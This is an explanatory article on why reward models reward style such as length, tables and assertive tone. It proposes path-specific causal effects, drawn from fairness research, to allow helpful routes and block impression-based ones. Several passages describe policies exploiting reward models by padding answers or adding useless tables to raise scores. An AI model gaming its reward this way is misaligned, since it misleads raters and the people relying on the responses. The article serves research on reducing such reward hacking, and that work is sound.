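# Path-specific causal effects as a rule for which response features a reward model may use

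## Why do reward models reward style, and what would a causal rule change?

A reward model is a neural network that scores a response to a prompt, and the score is meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers train the reward model on human judgments, then use its scores to train the policy, the language model that writes the responses. Human judgments reflect more than substance, so reward models learn to give higher scores for length, bold text, lists and a confident tone as well as for correct and useful content, and policies learn to produce whatever scores well. Surface features are the measurable properties of how a response presents its content, and together they make up its style.

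Many remedies try to remove a surface feature's influence on the reward altogether. The drawback is that style sometimes helps the reader. For example, the prices of six phone plans are easier to compare in a table than in a paragraph. A more selective remedy would draw on causal inference, the study of how changing one quantity affects another. A feature can affect the reward along several causal paths, and a rule could permit some of these paths and forbid others. A path-specific effect is the change in an outcome that comes only through chosen paths.

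### Learning from comparisons

The usual starting point is an existing language model. In the procedure that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, lays out, engineers attach a small output layer that turns the network's final internal state into a single number, the score r. Each training example contains a prompt, the response that a rater chose and the response that the rater rejected. The rater supplies no score, only a choice. The link between the two is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which makes the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depend on the difference between their scores:

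P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of one point gives 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives 88 percent. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every response changes none of them. A score therefore has meaning only relative to another score for the same prompt.

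Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty, or loss, for each comparison is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is about 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores it one point lower.

The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy toward responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This was the last of three steps in the recipe for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Recipes have since grown more elaborate and rely heavily on rewards that a program can verify, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right, but they still use preference-based reward models. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,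 the final training stage of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, combined both kinds of reward. One would expect the problem of style to persist roughly where preference-based reward models are still used, since no program can check whether an explanation is clear.

### Why any predictive feature gets used

The loss contains the reason. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the score is a weighted sum of features of the response, and let f be one of them, say its length. Let p be the probability that the model currently gives to the rater's actual choice. One step of training on a comparison then changes the weight of f in proportion to

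(1 − p) · (f(chosen) − f(rejected))

This expression does not depend on why the rater chose as they did. At the start of training, when all weights are zero, p is one half for every comparison, so the weight on length increases if the chosen responses are longer on average. The increase is the same whether the raters liked length for its own sake, were misled by it, or wanted details that made the responses longer.

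*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens in general for direct preference optimization, a method that skips the separate reward model and applies the same logistic loss to the policy itself. The paper divides the features of a response into core features, on which the preference really depends, and spurious ones. A spurious feature can gain influence in two ways. It may predict the winner directly, because winners have more of it on average, or it may pick up some of the core features' predictive power, because differences in it are correlated with differences in them. Both patterns come from the source of the comparisons, so more data from the same source would make the estimates of the wrong weights more precise without correcting them.

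That analysis assumes that substance alone decides raters' preferences, but other features sway real raters too. People often find complex answers hard to evaluate, as the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out, and visible signs of effort are easier to judge than accuracy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) collects the published evidence on these biases. Annotators tend to pick the longer of two responses, enough that a language model told to prefer length reproduces about 57 percent of human choices in two large datasets. They also favor responses that agree with what the user already believes, mark down expressions of uncertainty, and notice fewer factual errors when the text is assertive.

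But the same collection also contains evidence that some of the link between length and reward reflects real information, since a more detailed answer can be more helpful. A reward model that has learned to favor length has therefore learned a mixture of a preference for useful detail and a preference for length itself, and the comparisons aren't labeled to separate the two.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives the example of two answers to the question of why leaves change color in autumn. One is long, opens with an exclamation, uses bold text, and attributes the colors to an "autumn hormone" that does not exist. The other is short and plain, and correctly explains that chlorophyll fades and other pigments show through. FsfairX, a publicly available reward model, scored the false answer at −3.0312 and the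 true one at −3.0468. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this gives the false answer barely more than a 50% chance of being preferred. But the true answer should have scored clearly higher, and the false answer's presentation seems to have offset its error.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models more systematically. Each grade-school mathematics problem had three answers: a wrong one, a correct one of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer was padded. None of the five did. An older model preferred the correct answer no more often than chance when the answers had their normal lengths, but did so at a high rate when the correct answer was padded. Several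 newer models marked the padded answer down, sometimes below a shorter wrong answer. Their makers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can produce the reverse bias. Accuracy also fell by 22.6 percent on average when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty.

The newer models matter here because they show what happens when a correction treats a feature as wholly bad.

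### Causes, interventions and mediators

A rater's choices cannot directly show how the rater would have chosen if one feature of the response had been different. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) argue in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that a robust reward model has to answer such "what if" questions, and that this requires causal assumptions as well as data. A causal model supplies those assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*, it predicts the effects of interventions and determines the truth or probability of counterfactual claims.

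The standard form is the structural causal model, which Pearl defines in *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012). Each variable has an equation, v = f(pa, u), that gives its value as a function of its direct causes pa (its "parents") and background factors u. A causal graph represents these equations, with an arrow X → Y wherever X is a direct cause of Y. An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves every other equation unchanged. A counterfactual, Y_x(u), is the value Y would have had under that intervention, given background factors u.

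These notions correspond to different questions, which *Facing the Challenges of Developing Fair Risk Scoring Models* labels seeing, doing and imagining. Seeing means asking how raters score responses that happen to contain a table. Doing means asking how they would score responses if an editor added tables to them. Imagining means asking what rating an already rated response would have received without its table. We can answer only the first question from raw preference data without further assumptions.

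A mediator is a variable on a causal path between a cause and an outcome, as M is in X → M → Y. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of sailors' diet, which affects scurvy through vitamin C. Often a cause also has a second route that bypasses the mediator. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a birth-control pill that doctors suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which encourages thrombosis, so one route raises the risk while the other lowers it. The total effect is the sum of the two routes' effects and can hide both.

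Pearl also distinguishes blocking a path from fixing a variable, which matters for any rule about style. Suppose a drug causes headaches, and patients with headaches take aspirin, which also affects their recovery. A manufacturer who removes this side effect cuts only the path from drug to headache. Patients still get headaches for other reasons and still take aspirin for them.

### A table that informs and impresses

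A small invented example shows the same structure in a response. Let Q be the amount of correct content. Let S be 1 if the answer takes the form of a table and 0 if it is plain prose, and let T be 1 if the content suits a table and 0 if it does not. The reader's comprehension C and the rating R follow from two equations:

C = 0.5Q + 0.5·S·T

R = 2C + 0.8·S

The product S·T means that a table aids comprehension only where the content suits one. A table suits a comparison of prices, for example, but not an account of why a treaty failed. The term 0.8·S represents only the rater's impression, since the rater thinks better of a response with a table whether or not the table helps. R serves as the underlying score in the Bradley–Terry formula.

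| Response | Q | T | S | Comprehension C | Rating R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| B | 3.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 3.4 |

Response A scores 1.4 points higher than Response B, so a rater would choose it about 80 percent of the time. A has less correct content than B but leaves the reader with a better understanding. By that measure it should win, though by less than 1.4 points.

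Layout affects the rating both through comprehension, S → C → R, and directly, S → R. Without its table, response A would have a comprehension of 1.5 and a rating of 3.0. The table therefore adds 1.8 points to A's rating, 1.0 through comprehension and 0.8 directly, through impression. Forcing B's content into a table would raise its rating from 3.4 to 4.2 without changing how much its reader understood. A policy optimized for reward would gain as much from that table as from adding 0.8 units of correct content, and the table is very likely easier to produce.

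A reward model trained to predict R learns both routes. Banning the influence of formatting removes both, so A scores 3.0 and B scores 3.4, and the model prefers the response that leaves its reader understanding less. Allowing that influence causes the opposite error, because it rewards tables that don't help the reader. A plain answer with Q = 4 whose content does not suit a table gives its reader a comprehension of 2.0, but its rating of 4.0 is below the 4.2 that B gets with its useless table. Allowing tables only where they suit the content would prevent this, but A would still get its 0.8 points for impression.

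Existing corrections mostly work at this coarse level. Lamparth and colleagues observe that a feature such as length can involve several mechanisms at once, while current methods act on the feature as a whole. They warn that any finer division needs stronger assumptions than preference data alone provide. The causal proposal would need such assumptions to keep the route S → C → R and block S → R, so that a table could raise the reward only by as much as it helps the reader understand.

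## What does fairness research mean by permissible and impermissible paths?

The idea of letting a cause influence an outcome along only some paths comes from research on discrimination in automated decisions. In that research, the cause is a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and the outcome is a decision about a loan, a job or a university place. Researchers began with a rule that blocks every path from the attribute to the decision. They then chose to block only some paths because the rule seemed too strict in some cases.

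### Counterfactual fairness

The simplest safeguard is to leave the protected attribute out of the model's inputs. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of an imagined car insurer to show how this can fail. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to choose red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to choose red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges this group, even if it doesn't use race to set prices.

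Their own criterion compares each person with a counterfactual version of the same person. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other observed attributes, U the unobserved background factors and Ŷ the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a,

P(Ŷ_a(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_a′(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every outcome y and every other value a′ that A could take. Working out the right-hand side takes three steps: infer the person's background factors from what we observe, set A to a′, and recompute everything that A affects. Had the driver belonged to the other group, the car might have been blue, and the premium must not change with it.

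A simple way to satisfy the criterion is to predict only from non-descendants of A, the variables that A does not cause directly or indirectly. Changing A does not affect these variables, so the prediction stays the same. When A is race or sex, few observed facts about a person qualify, so one often has to predict from estimates of the background factors. In a linear version of the insurance example, the preference for red cars is X = αA + βU and accident risk is γU, where U is aggressiveness. A regression on X alone is unfair. A regression on both X and A yields (γ/β)(X − αA), which equals γU. The fair predictor needs the driver's race to subtract its effect on car choice.

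The method makes predictions somewhat less accurate. Kusner and colleagues used survey data on 21,790 American law students to predict first-year grades from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex influence all of these, so they kept only the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. Their predictions had a root mean squared error of 0.918, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the data, including race and sex. Whether the remaining part of a score is free of race's influence depends on the causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that even experiments on every variable generally cannot refute such a model's counterfactual assumptions.

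### When blocking every path is too strict

The standard example is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. In the dataset of 4,526 applicants used in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018), the university admitted 45.5 percent of the men and 30.4 percent of the women. But women applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) recounts that women had a slightly higher acceptance rate than men after adjustment for department.

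Sex thus affected admission along the path sex → department → decision, and there may have been no harmful direct path sex → decision. Counterfactual fairness blocks both paths. Because the choice of department is a descendant of sex, it lets the decision depend only on the part of that choice that sex did not cause. But a university can hardly ignore which department a student applied to when its departments have very different numbers of places per applicant.

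Kusner and colleagues discuss this case in a supplement and judge the path through department acceptable if the applicant controlled that choice. This is a moral judgment, and someone who thinks earlier schooling had narrowed women's choices might reject it. Their modified definition takes the judgment as an input, in the form of a list of unfair paths. Any attribute that lies on none of these paths keeps its observed value when A changes. If the list contains only the direct path, the question for Berkeley is whether a woman would have received the same decision as a man applying to the same department.

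### Resolving variables and forbidden paths

Kilbertus and colleagues reach a similar rule by classifying variables. The protected attribute influences a resolving variable in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. Department choice could be a resolving variable. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if any causal path from the attribute to the decision avoids all resolving variables. This is the skeptical viewpoint, in which paths are suspect by default. Under the opposite, benevolent viewpoint, a path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy, such as a name that suggests a person's race. The choice between these viewpoints matters most for paths that nobody has considered.

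They also prove that no statistical criterion computed from observed data can determine in general whether a predictor discriminates. They construct two populations to show this. The best predictor uses only a resolving variable in the first population, but uses the protected attribute and another feature in the second. The attribute, features, outcomes and predictions have the same joint distribution in both populations, so distinguishing the discriminatory predictor from the innocent one requires causal knowledge.

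In their view, judging each path would be more comprehensive but tedious. An example in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) suggests that it is sometimes unavoidable. An applicant's sex may affect a construction firm's hiring decision directly, or indirectly through the number of children the applicant has or a test of physical strength. Nabi and Shpitser permit the path through the test, because the work requires strength, and forbid the other two. For an accounting job, the path through the test might also be discriminatory.

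Having children may also affect the test result, which creates the path sex → children → test → decision. The test then lies on both a permitted path and a forbidden one. If we call it a resolving variable, we permit the influence of sex through children as well as through strength. The modified definition from the supplement would count the test among the variables on unfair paths and so forbid both influences. The rule therefore has to distinguish between the arrows that lead into the test.

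Nabi and Shpitser define discrimination as a protected attribute's path-specific effect along the forbidden paths. They fit a predictive model by maximizing its likelihood while requiring the estimated effect to stay within narrow bounds. In predicting reoffending among defendants in Broward County, Florida, they forbade the direct influence of race and permitted its influence through prior convictions. The constraint lowered accuracy from 67.8 to 66.4 percent, while dropping race from the model lowered it to 64.0 percent. On a widely used income dataset, they blocked the direct effect of sex and its effect through marital status, and accuracy fell from 82 to 72 percent.

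### Computing a path-specific counterfactual

*Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) uses a small graph of college admissions to show how to change an attribute along one path. Race (A) affects educational opportunities (E), which affect both academic preparation (M) and the admissions test score (T). Preparation also affects the score. The committee bases its decision (D) on race and the test score. Suppose it accepts racial differences that arise through preparation but objects to the path A → E → T → D, which may reflect access to test coaching. Calculating the effect of race along this path takes three steps.

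1. Fix the applicant's background factors.
2. Set A to its original value and compute every other variable in causal order.
3. Set A to the changed value and go through the variables again. Each variable receives the changed value from a parent if the arrow between them lies on the chosen path, and the original value from every other parent.

In an invented example, let A be 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 otherwise, and let E = 5 − 2A, M = 2E + u and T = 4E + 3M, where u is the applicant's own diligence. The committee admits anyone with a score of at least 40. The applicant in the table has A = 1 and u = 1.

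| Variable | Original | A changed along every path | A changed along A → E → T → D only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities E | 3 | 5 | 5 for T, 3 for M |
| Preparation M | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Test score T | 33 | 53 | 41 |
| Decision D | reject | admit | admit |

In the last column the test score is 4·5 + 3·7 = 41, because T receives the changed value of E and the original value of M. The forbidden path lowers this applicant's score by 8 points, enough to change the decision, and the permitted path through preparation lowers it by another 12. The calculation gives E two values at once, which no real student could have. We can still calculate the effect if we know the equations, but data alone can't identify it because of E's double role. A variable with this double role is called a recanting witness.

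Chiappa and Gillam apply this kind of calculation to individuals. They define a decision as fair to a person if the person would have received the same decision had their protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Their method infers the person's background factors, then recomputes the affected variables without the unfair contribution. In the example, the committee would correct the applicant's score from 33 to 41 and use the corrected score to decide. Nabi and Shpitser instead average over the variables downstream of a forbidden path, which discards the information those variables contain about the individual.

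The correction reached 79.4 percent accuracy after 15,000 training steps, compared with Nabi and Shpitser's 72 percent on the same income data with the same paths blocked. But if the causal model is wrong, part of the attribute's influence ends up in the inferred background factors and survives the correction. Chiappa and Gillam added a penalty to make those factors similar for men and women. With further training, accuracy dropped to 74 percent, no better than a classifier that ignores its inputs. The gain therefore depends on when training stops and on whether the factors contain little enough of the attribute's influence at that point.

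### Are such rules worse for everyone?

Nilforoshan and colleagues argue that rules of this kind usually defeat the aims of the people who adopt them. They consider a college that can admit only a fixed share of its applicants. Its decision-makers all want more graduates and, to differing degrees, more students from an underrepresented group. To each of them, admitting an applicant with file x is worth

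u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ·1[x belongs to the group]

where 1[…] equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, and λ ≥ 0 is the weight that the decision-maker puts on diversity. An admission rule is path-specifically fair if, among applicants who share certain characteristics W, the admission rate would stay the same if race changed along the forbidden paths. The theorem concerns strong Pareto dominance, which means that another rule, with no more places, is better by the standard of every one of these decision-makers. For almost every population, there is such an alternative to any path-specifically fair rule.

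The theorem assumes that the decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how applicants rank within each racial group, so they differ only over how much weight to give group membership. It also assumes that the values u(x) vary continuously across applicants, without large clusters at a single value, and that W takes finitely many values, at least two of which occur in every racial group. "Almost every" excludes only a set of populations that is negligible in a precise mathematical sense.

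The reasoning is roughly that any rule without a better alternative has to set a cutoff for each group and admit the applicants whose value lies above it. The number of places and the fairness condition for one value of W already determine the cutoffs, so they would satisfy the condition for a second value of W only by coincidence.

In the more extreme admissions example, Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 applicants, forbade the path A → E → T → D, and let W be race and test score, which are all the committee sees. The best rule that met the definition was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance of admission, whatever their score. Another rule would have produced both more graduates and a more diverse class.

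The argument starts with the kind of file that has the highest chance of admission. Its chance must equal the average chance of the files that the same applicants might have had as members of the other group. Since no file has a higher chance, every file in that average must have the maximum chance too. If any test score is possible in the counterfactual, the average covers every file in the other group. The chance of each remaining file must equal an average over these, so it is also the maximum. This argument changes the race in the file along with the score. If the race that the committee sees stays unchanged, as in the three-step calculation above, the same argument equalizes chances only within each group.

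The lottery result also has exceptions. If a change of race shifted every score by the same constant, the committee could comply by setting the two groups' cutoffs apart by that constant. The result also does not apply when the fairness condition concerns broader averages, as in Nabi and Shpitser's version. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that such rules are typically still dominated, but the theorem as stated does not cover a constraint on one average for the whole population, which has only a single value of W.

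The objection depends on judging rules by their results. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself for race to affect admission through access to coaching might be willing to have fewer students graduate in order to prevent it. The rule is harder to defend when it also admits fewer members of the group it was supposed to protect, as it did in the simulation.

### Pricing each path

Plečko and Bareinboim, in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, also find that causal fairness almost always has a cost, measured in their case as lost accuracy, but they attach a separate price to each path. If S is the set of paths already blocked and S′ is a larger set, the path-specific excess loss of going from S to S′ is

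PSEL(S → S′) = E[L(Ŷ^S′, Y)] − E[L(Ŷ^S, Y)]

Here L measures prediction error and Y is the true outcome. Ŷ^S is the most accurate predictor that blocks the paths in S and keeps the attribute's effect along every other path equal to its effect on Y. The separate losses add up to the total loss from blocking all the paths.

Suppose an attribute A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a mediator is M = A + noise, where the noise has variance 1. The outcome is Y = A + M + further noise, so the best unconstrained predictor is A + M. In the simplest treatment, blocking the direct effect means dropping the term A from this predictor, and blocking the indirect effect means dropping M. Dropping A first adds 0.5 to the mean squared error, and dropping M afterwards adds 2.5. In the reverse order, each step adds 1.5. The total is 3 either way, but the increase in error from blocking a path depends on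 which others are already blocked. Plečko and Bareinboim average over all the orders, which gives an increase of 1 for the direct path and 2 for the indirect one.

The increase in prediction loss also depends on the definition of fairness. Counterfactual fairness would allow the predictor M − A, in which the direct and indirect influences of A cancel, and the total increase would fall from 3 to 2. Plečko and Bareinboim rule out this predictor because they require each influence to be zero separately.

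Researchers have compared paths by dividing the reduction in the gap between groups by the excess loss. In 2018 US census data on salaries, blocking the direct effect of sex reduced the gap in predicted pay with the least excess loss. In the Florida records, blocking the path from race through offense history and current charge lowered a standard accuracy measure the most, by about 12 percent. Blocking the association that runs through age and sex lowered it by about 6 percent, and blocking the direct effect lowered it by almost nothing. The path through offense history accounted for more of the gap, but blocking it reduced the gap less for each unit of accuracy lost.

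These measures of lost accuracy don't refute the dominance objection, since they leave out aims such as diversity. They do let a decision-maker reject a constraint that greatly reduces accuracy and keep the others. They also measure accuracy against the recorded outcome, which may itself contain the bias. Arrest records reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes, so a model that corrects for patrols will predict arrests less well. Similarly, a reward model that stopped rewarding useless tables would predict raters' choices less well, and part of its excess loss would be a sign that the correction had worked.

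A path's excess loss also bears on whether to permit it. Under the business necessity exception to the disparate impact doctrine in US employment law, an employer may sometimes use a criterion that correlates with a protected attribute if the criterion matters enough to the business. The higher a path's excess loss, the stronger its claim to business necessity would be.

A permissible path can still lead to discrimination if its influence has no limit. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (2022) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders turn down applicants from certain neighborhoods. A lender may have good reasons to consider a house's location, but if it can give the address any weight, the permissible path from race through address can do the same harm as the impermissible direct path.

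The definition of Ŷ^S already includes one possible limit. Along a permitted path, the attribute may affect the prediction only as much as it affects the true outcome. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), Plečko and Bareinboim use business necessity to connect two standards. If no path counts as necessary, average predictions should be equal across groups. As more paths count as necessary, the requirement gets closer to the second standard, that a given prediction should imply the same expected outcome in every group.

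Yes-or-no decisions can also be a problem because a cutoff can magnify a small difference. A cutoff at 50 percent rejects an applicant with a 49 percent predicted chance of success and accepts one with 51 percent. *Mind the Gap* (2024) therefore distinguishes two degrees of permission. Under weak business necessity, the attribute may affect the score only as much as it affects the true outcome, and the cutoff may not add to the difference. Under strong business necessity, the same limit applies to the score, but the cutoff may add to the difference by any amount.

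## How does the idea carry over from people to responses?

To apply counterfactual fairness to a reward model, we replace the person with a response, and race or sex with a surface feature such as layout or length. We then ask what reward the response would have received if that feature had been different. The other parts of the definition have fairly natural counterparts.

| Fairness | Reward modeling |
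|---|---|
| Applicant | Response, together with its prompt |
| Protected attribute, such as sex | Surface feature, such as a table |
| Background factors, such as diligence | Content, prompt and anything else the feature does not affect |
| Decision | Reward |
| Permissible path: sex → department → admission | Table → comprehension → reward |
| Impermissible path: sex → admission | Table → impression → reward |

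A rule that blocks every path becomes counterfactual invariance. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, define it for a spurious factor Z, such as length, and a prompt-response pair, written here as W. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

r(W(z)) = r(W(z′)) for all values z and z′

where W(z) is the pair we would have observed if Z had been z. Under this rule, a table can earn no credit for helping the reader. Keeping that credit requires a rule about particular paths, and the available paths depend on how one draws the graph.

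### Three ways to draw the graph

The most literal way to carry the idea over is to treat a surface feature, such as length, as a cause, just as the protected attribute is for people. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) draws content and length as joint causes of the text. The two may affect each other, and both affect the reward only through the text. With this graph, a rule can forbid any effect that length has on the reward while content stays the same. A longer response that says more can still get a higher reward, because the extra reward comes through content. But the rule does not distinguish padding that impresses the rater from a slower explanation that a beginner finds easier to follow.

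Wang and colleagues add a direct arrow from the spurious factor to the human label to represent the raters' bias. One could forbid only that arrow and still allow influence through the text. Counterfactual invariance forbids both, since it allows the reward to depend only on the part of the text that the factor does not affect.

The earlier *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) treats length as a confounder in its causal graph, meaning that length may be correlated with the other features of a response because they share a cause. If that were length's only role, comparing responses of equal length would reveal the effect of everything else. But this comparison misses part of a response's quality if the response is good partly because of its length.

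In a second kind of graph, the whole response is the cause and style is a mediator. Shinoda and colleagues treat the prompt-response pair as the cause, the score as the outcome, and a set of neurons in the reward model as the mediator. The activity of these neurons correlates with features such as length and bold text. They hold these neurons at fixed values and let the rest of the network process the text as usual. In the autumn leaves example, this made the true answer score higher than the false one, at −3.0625 against −3.1250.

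The cause can also be the language model that wrote the response. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzes votes from Compar:IA, a French site where people compare the answers of two models. The basic analysis predicts the winner from the two models' identities. A second version adds the differences in their presentation features, so that a model's rating reflects its strength apart from presentation. According to *RRM* (2024), the length-controlled version of the AlpacaEval benchmark also estimates a direct effect of this kind. Such graphs are useful for asking whether a response, or a model, wins on anything besides style. They let one forbid style as a whole, but they can't forbid one use of style and permit another, because style has only one arrow to the outcome.

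The third graph continues past the text into the rater's mind. Most of its pieces come from Pryzant, Card and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties*. In their model a writer chooses a property, such as politeness, along with other properties, and produces a text. A reader perceives these properties, perhaps wrongly, and acts on the perception. For a rater who reads a response with a table, the two routes would be

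layout → text → comprehension → rating

layout → text → impression → rating

Only this graph lets one forbid the impression and permit the help.

There is some evidence that raters' perceptions can mislead them in this way. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that an assertive tone distorts annotators' judgments of errors. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a simpler case where evaluators watched a video of a robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when it was only in front of the ball. The paper proposes to model what the evaluator believes as a list of features and their strengths, and to interpret the feedback as being about the behavior the evaluator believed they saw instead of the actual behavior.

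The drawback of the third graph is that preference labels don't record comprehension or impression. Comprehension also has to mean what the reader actually understood. A neat table might make readers feel they have understood, and that feeling belongs on the path to be blocked.

### A path-specific reward

The three-step calculation from the admissions example carries over almost unchanged. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, restate Pearl's general version of it, which works arrow by arrow. Let s be the actual value of the surface feature S, let s* be the reference value, at which we hold the feature wherever we block it, and let g be the set of permitted arrows. Each variable V that S affects then takes the value

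V^g = f_V(P^g, B_{s*}, u)

Here f_V is the variable's ordinary equation and u stands for background factors. P contains the parents whose arrows into V are permitted, and they enter with the values that this same rule gives them, starting from S = s. B contains the other parents, which enter with the values they would have had if S had been s*. The path-specific reward is the value the rule gives to the rating:

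r_g = R^g = R_{s*} + (path-specific effect of changing S from s* to s along g)

If g contains every arrow, r_g is the ordinary rating. If g contains no arrow out of S, r_g is the rating the response would have received with the feature at its reference value.

In the table example, comprehension is C = 0.5Q + 0.5·S·T and the rating is R = 2C + 0.8·S. Suppose we block only the arrow S → R and take plain prose, S = 0, as the reference value. Comprehension still receives the actual layout, while the impression term receives the reference value, so

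r_g = 2·C(s) + 0.8·0

Response A then gets 2 · 2.0 = 4.0, and response B, which has no table, keeps its 3.4.

| Arrows blocked | Reward of A | Reward of B | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 3.4 | 80% |
| S → R | 4.0 | 3.4 | 65% |
| S → R and S → C | 3.0 | 3.4 | 40% |

A still wins, by 0.6 points instead of 1.4. Forcing B's content into a table no longer raises its reward, which stays at 3.4 because the table does not help B's reader. The plain answer with Q = 4, which raters scored below the table version of B, now beats that version by 4.0 to 3.4. In this example the path-specific reward is twice the reader's comprehension, but only because the made-up rating equation contains nothing else worth keeping.

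The example also simplifies by drawing separate arrows from the table to comprehension and to the rating. If we add the text as an intermediate node, as in the third graph, both routes start with the arrow from layout to text. The text then has the same double role as educational opportunities in the admissions example. We would have to compute comprehension from the version with the table and impression from the version without it, as if one rater had read both versions and kept the two reactions separate.

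### The rater and the reward model

In the calculation above, R is a person's rating. In much of the literature, R is the output of a trained reward model. This difference affects what we can know and change.

The causal process behind a human label runs from the text through the rater's perceptions to a choice. Nobody knows the equations for this process, and a rater who has already seen a response with a table cannot judge it afresh without the table. The score function of a trained reward model, by contrast, is a program that developers can run on any text as often as they like. They can also set the values of its internal units directly. Given an edited response, they can compute exactly how the score changes.

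It is easy to confuse what makes a response good with what a reward model computes. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides a reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal factors. It defines non-causal factors as those that do not influence the true reward, giving length and stylistic bias as examples, and requires the predicted reward to be independent of them. This requirement applies to the network, but the definition depends on what makes a response good, so inspecting the network could not confirm the assumption that length is non-causal.

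A reward model can learn a bias even when its raters have none. Suppose raters cared only about comprehension, so that R = 2C = Q + S·T, and suppose the reward model cannot tell whether content suits a table. If 60 percent of the tables in its training data suit their content, the model will learn to give every table a bonus of roughly 0.6 points, including the useless ones. Tables then have a direct effect on the model's reward that they never had on the raters' scores. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* analyzes only the annotation process and warns that reward models and learning algorithms may add biases of their own.

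A score function also has no variable for the reader's comprehension. Its internal paths run through neurons, and a neuron that responds to tables may encode both how much they help the reader and how much they impress the reader. Blocking that neuron could therefore remove both effects. The path-specific rule has to be defined on the process behind the rating, and one can then train a score function to reproduce the rule's results. The outcome is easier to check, at least in part, because anyone can add a useless table to a response and see whether the score goes up.

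### Where the analogy is weakest

An applicant has a sex before filling in an application, but a text has no length before it has words, so length can hardly be a cause of the text in the same sense. Fairness research has a version of this problem. Path-specific methods assume modularity, which means that one can change a single causal mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this assumption fails for sex, because many of its supposed effects are part of what it is to have that social status. Whether or not they are right about sex, there is little to dispute about length, because one cannot change a text's length without changing its words.

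Wang and colleagues concede that it is very hard to create a counterfactual of length 50 for a response of length 100. Kim and colleagues point out that content and length vary together in natural responses, so an ordinary edit for length tends to change the content too. They try to avoid this by generating pairs that differ in length but keep the same meaning, while allowing differences in tone, redundancy and structure. But a reader may need some of that redundancy. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) shows more generally that isolating the effect of one feature of a text requires approximating all the rest of its language, and that a poor approximation biases the estimate.

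Pryzant and colleagues avoid this problem by intervening on the writer instead of the text. One could actually tell a writer to be polite, and the instruction would come before the text exists. Telling a language model to answer in 50 words is just as well defined. To estimate such an effect from existing texts, they assume that readers perceive the property the writer intended, and that either value of the property can occur with any combination of the text's other properties. The second assumption is hard to satisfy for length, because no 50-word answer contains ten worked examples. An instruction to be brief will also make the writer leave things out, so its effect includes a change of content.

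The analogy fits some surface features better than others. Removing bold formatting from a finished response leaves every word in place. Turning a table into prose requires some rewriting, and changing a response's length consists entirely of rewriting.

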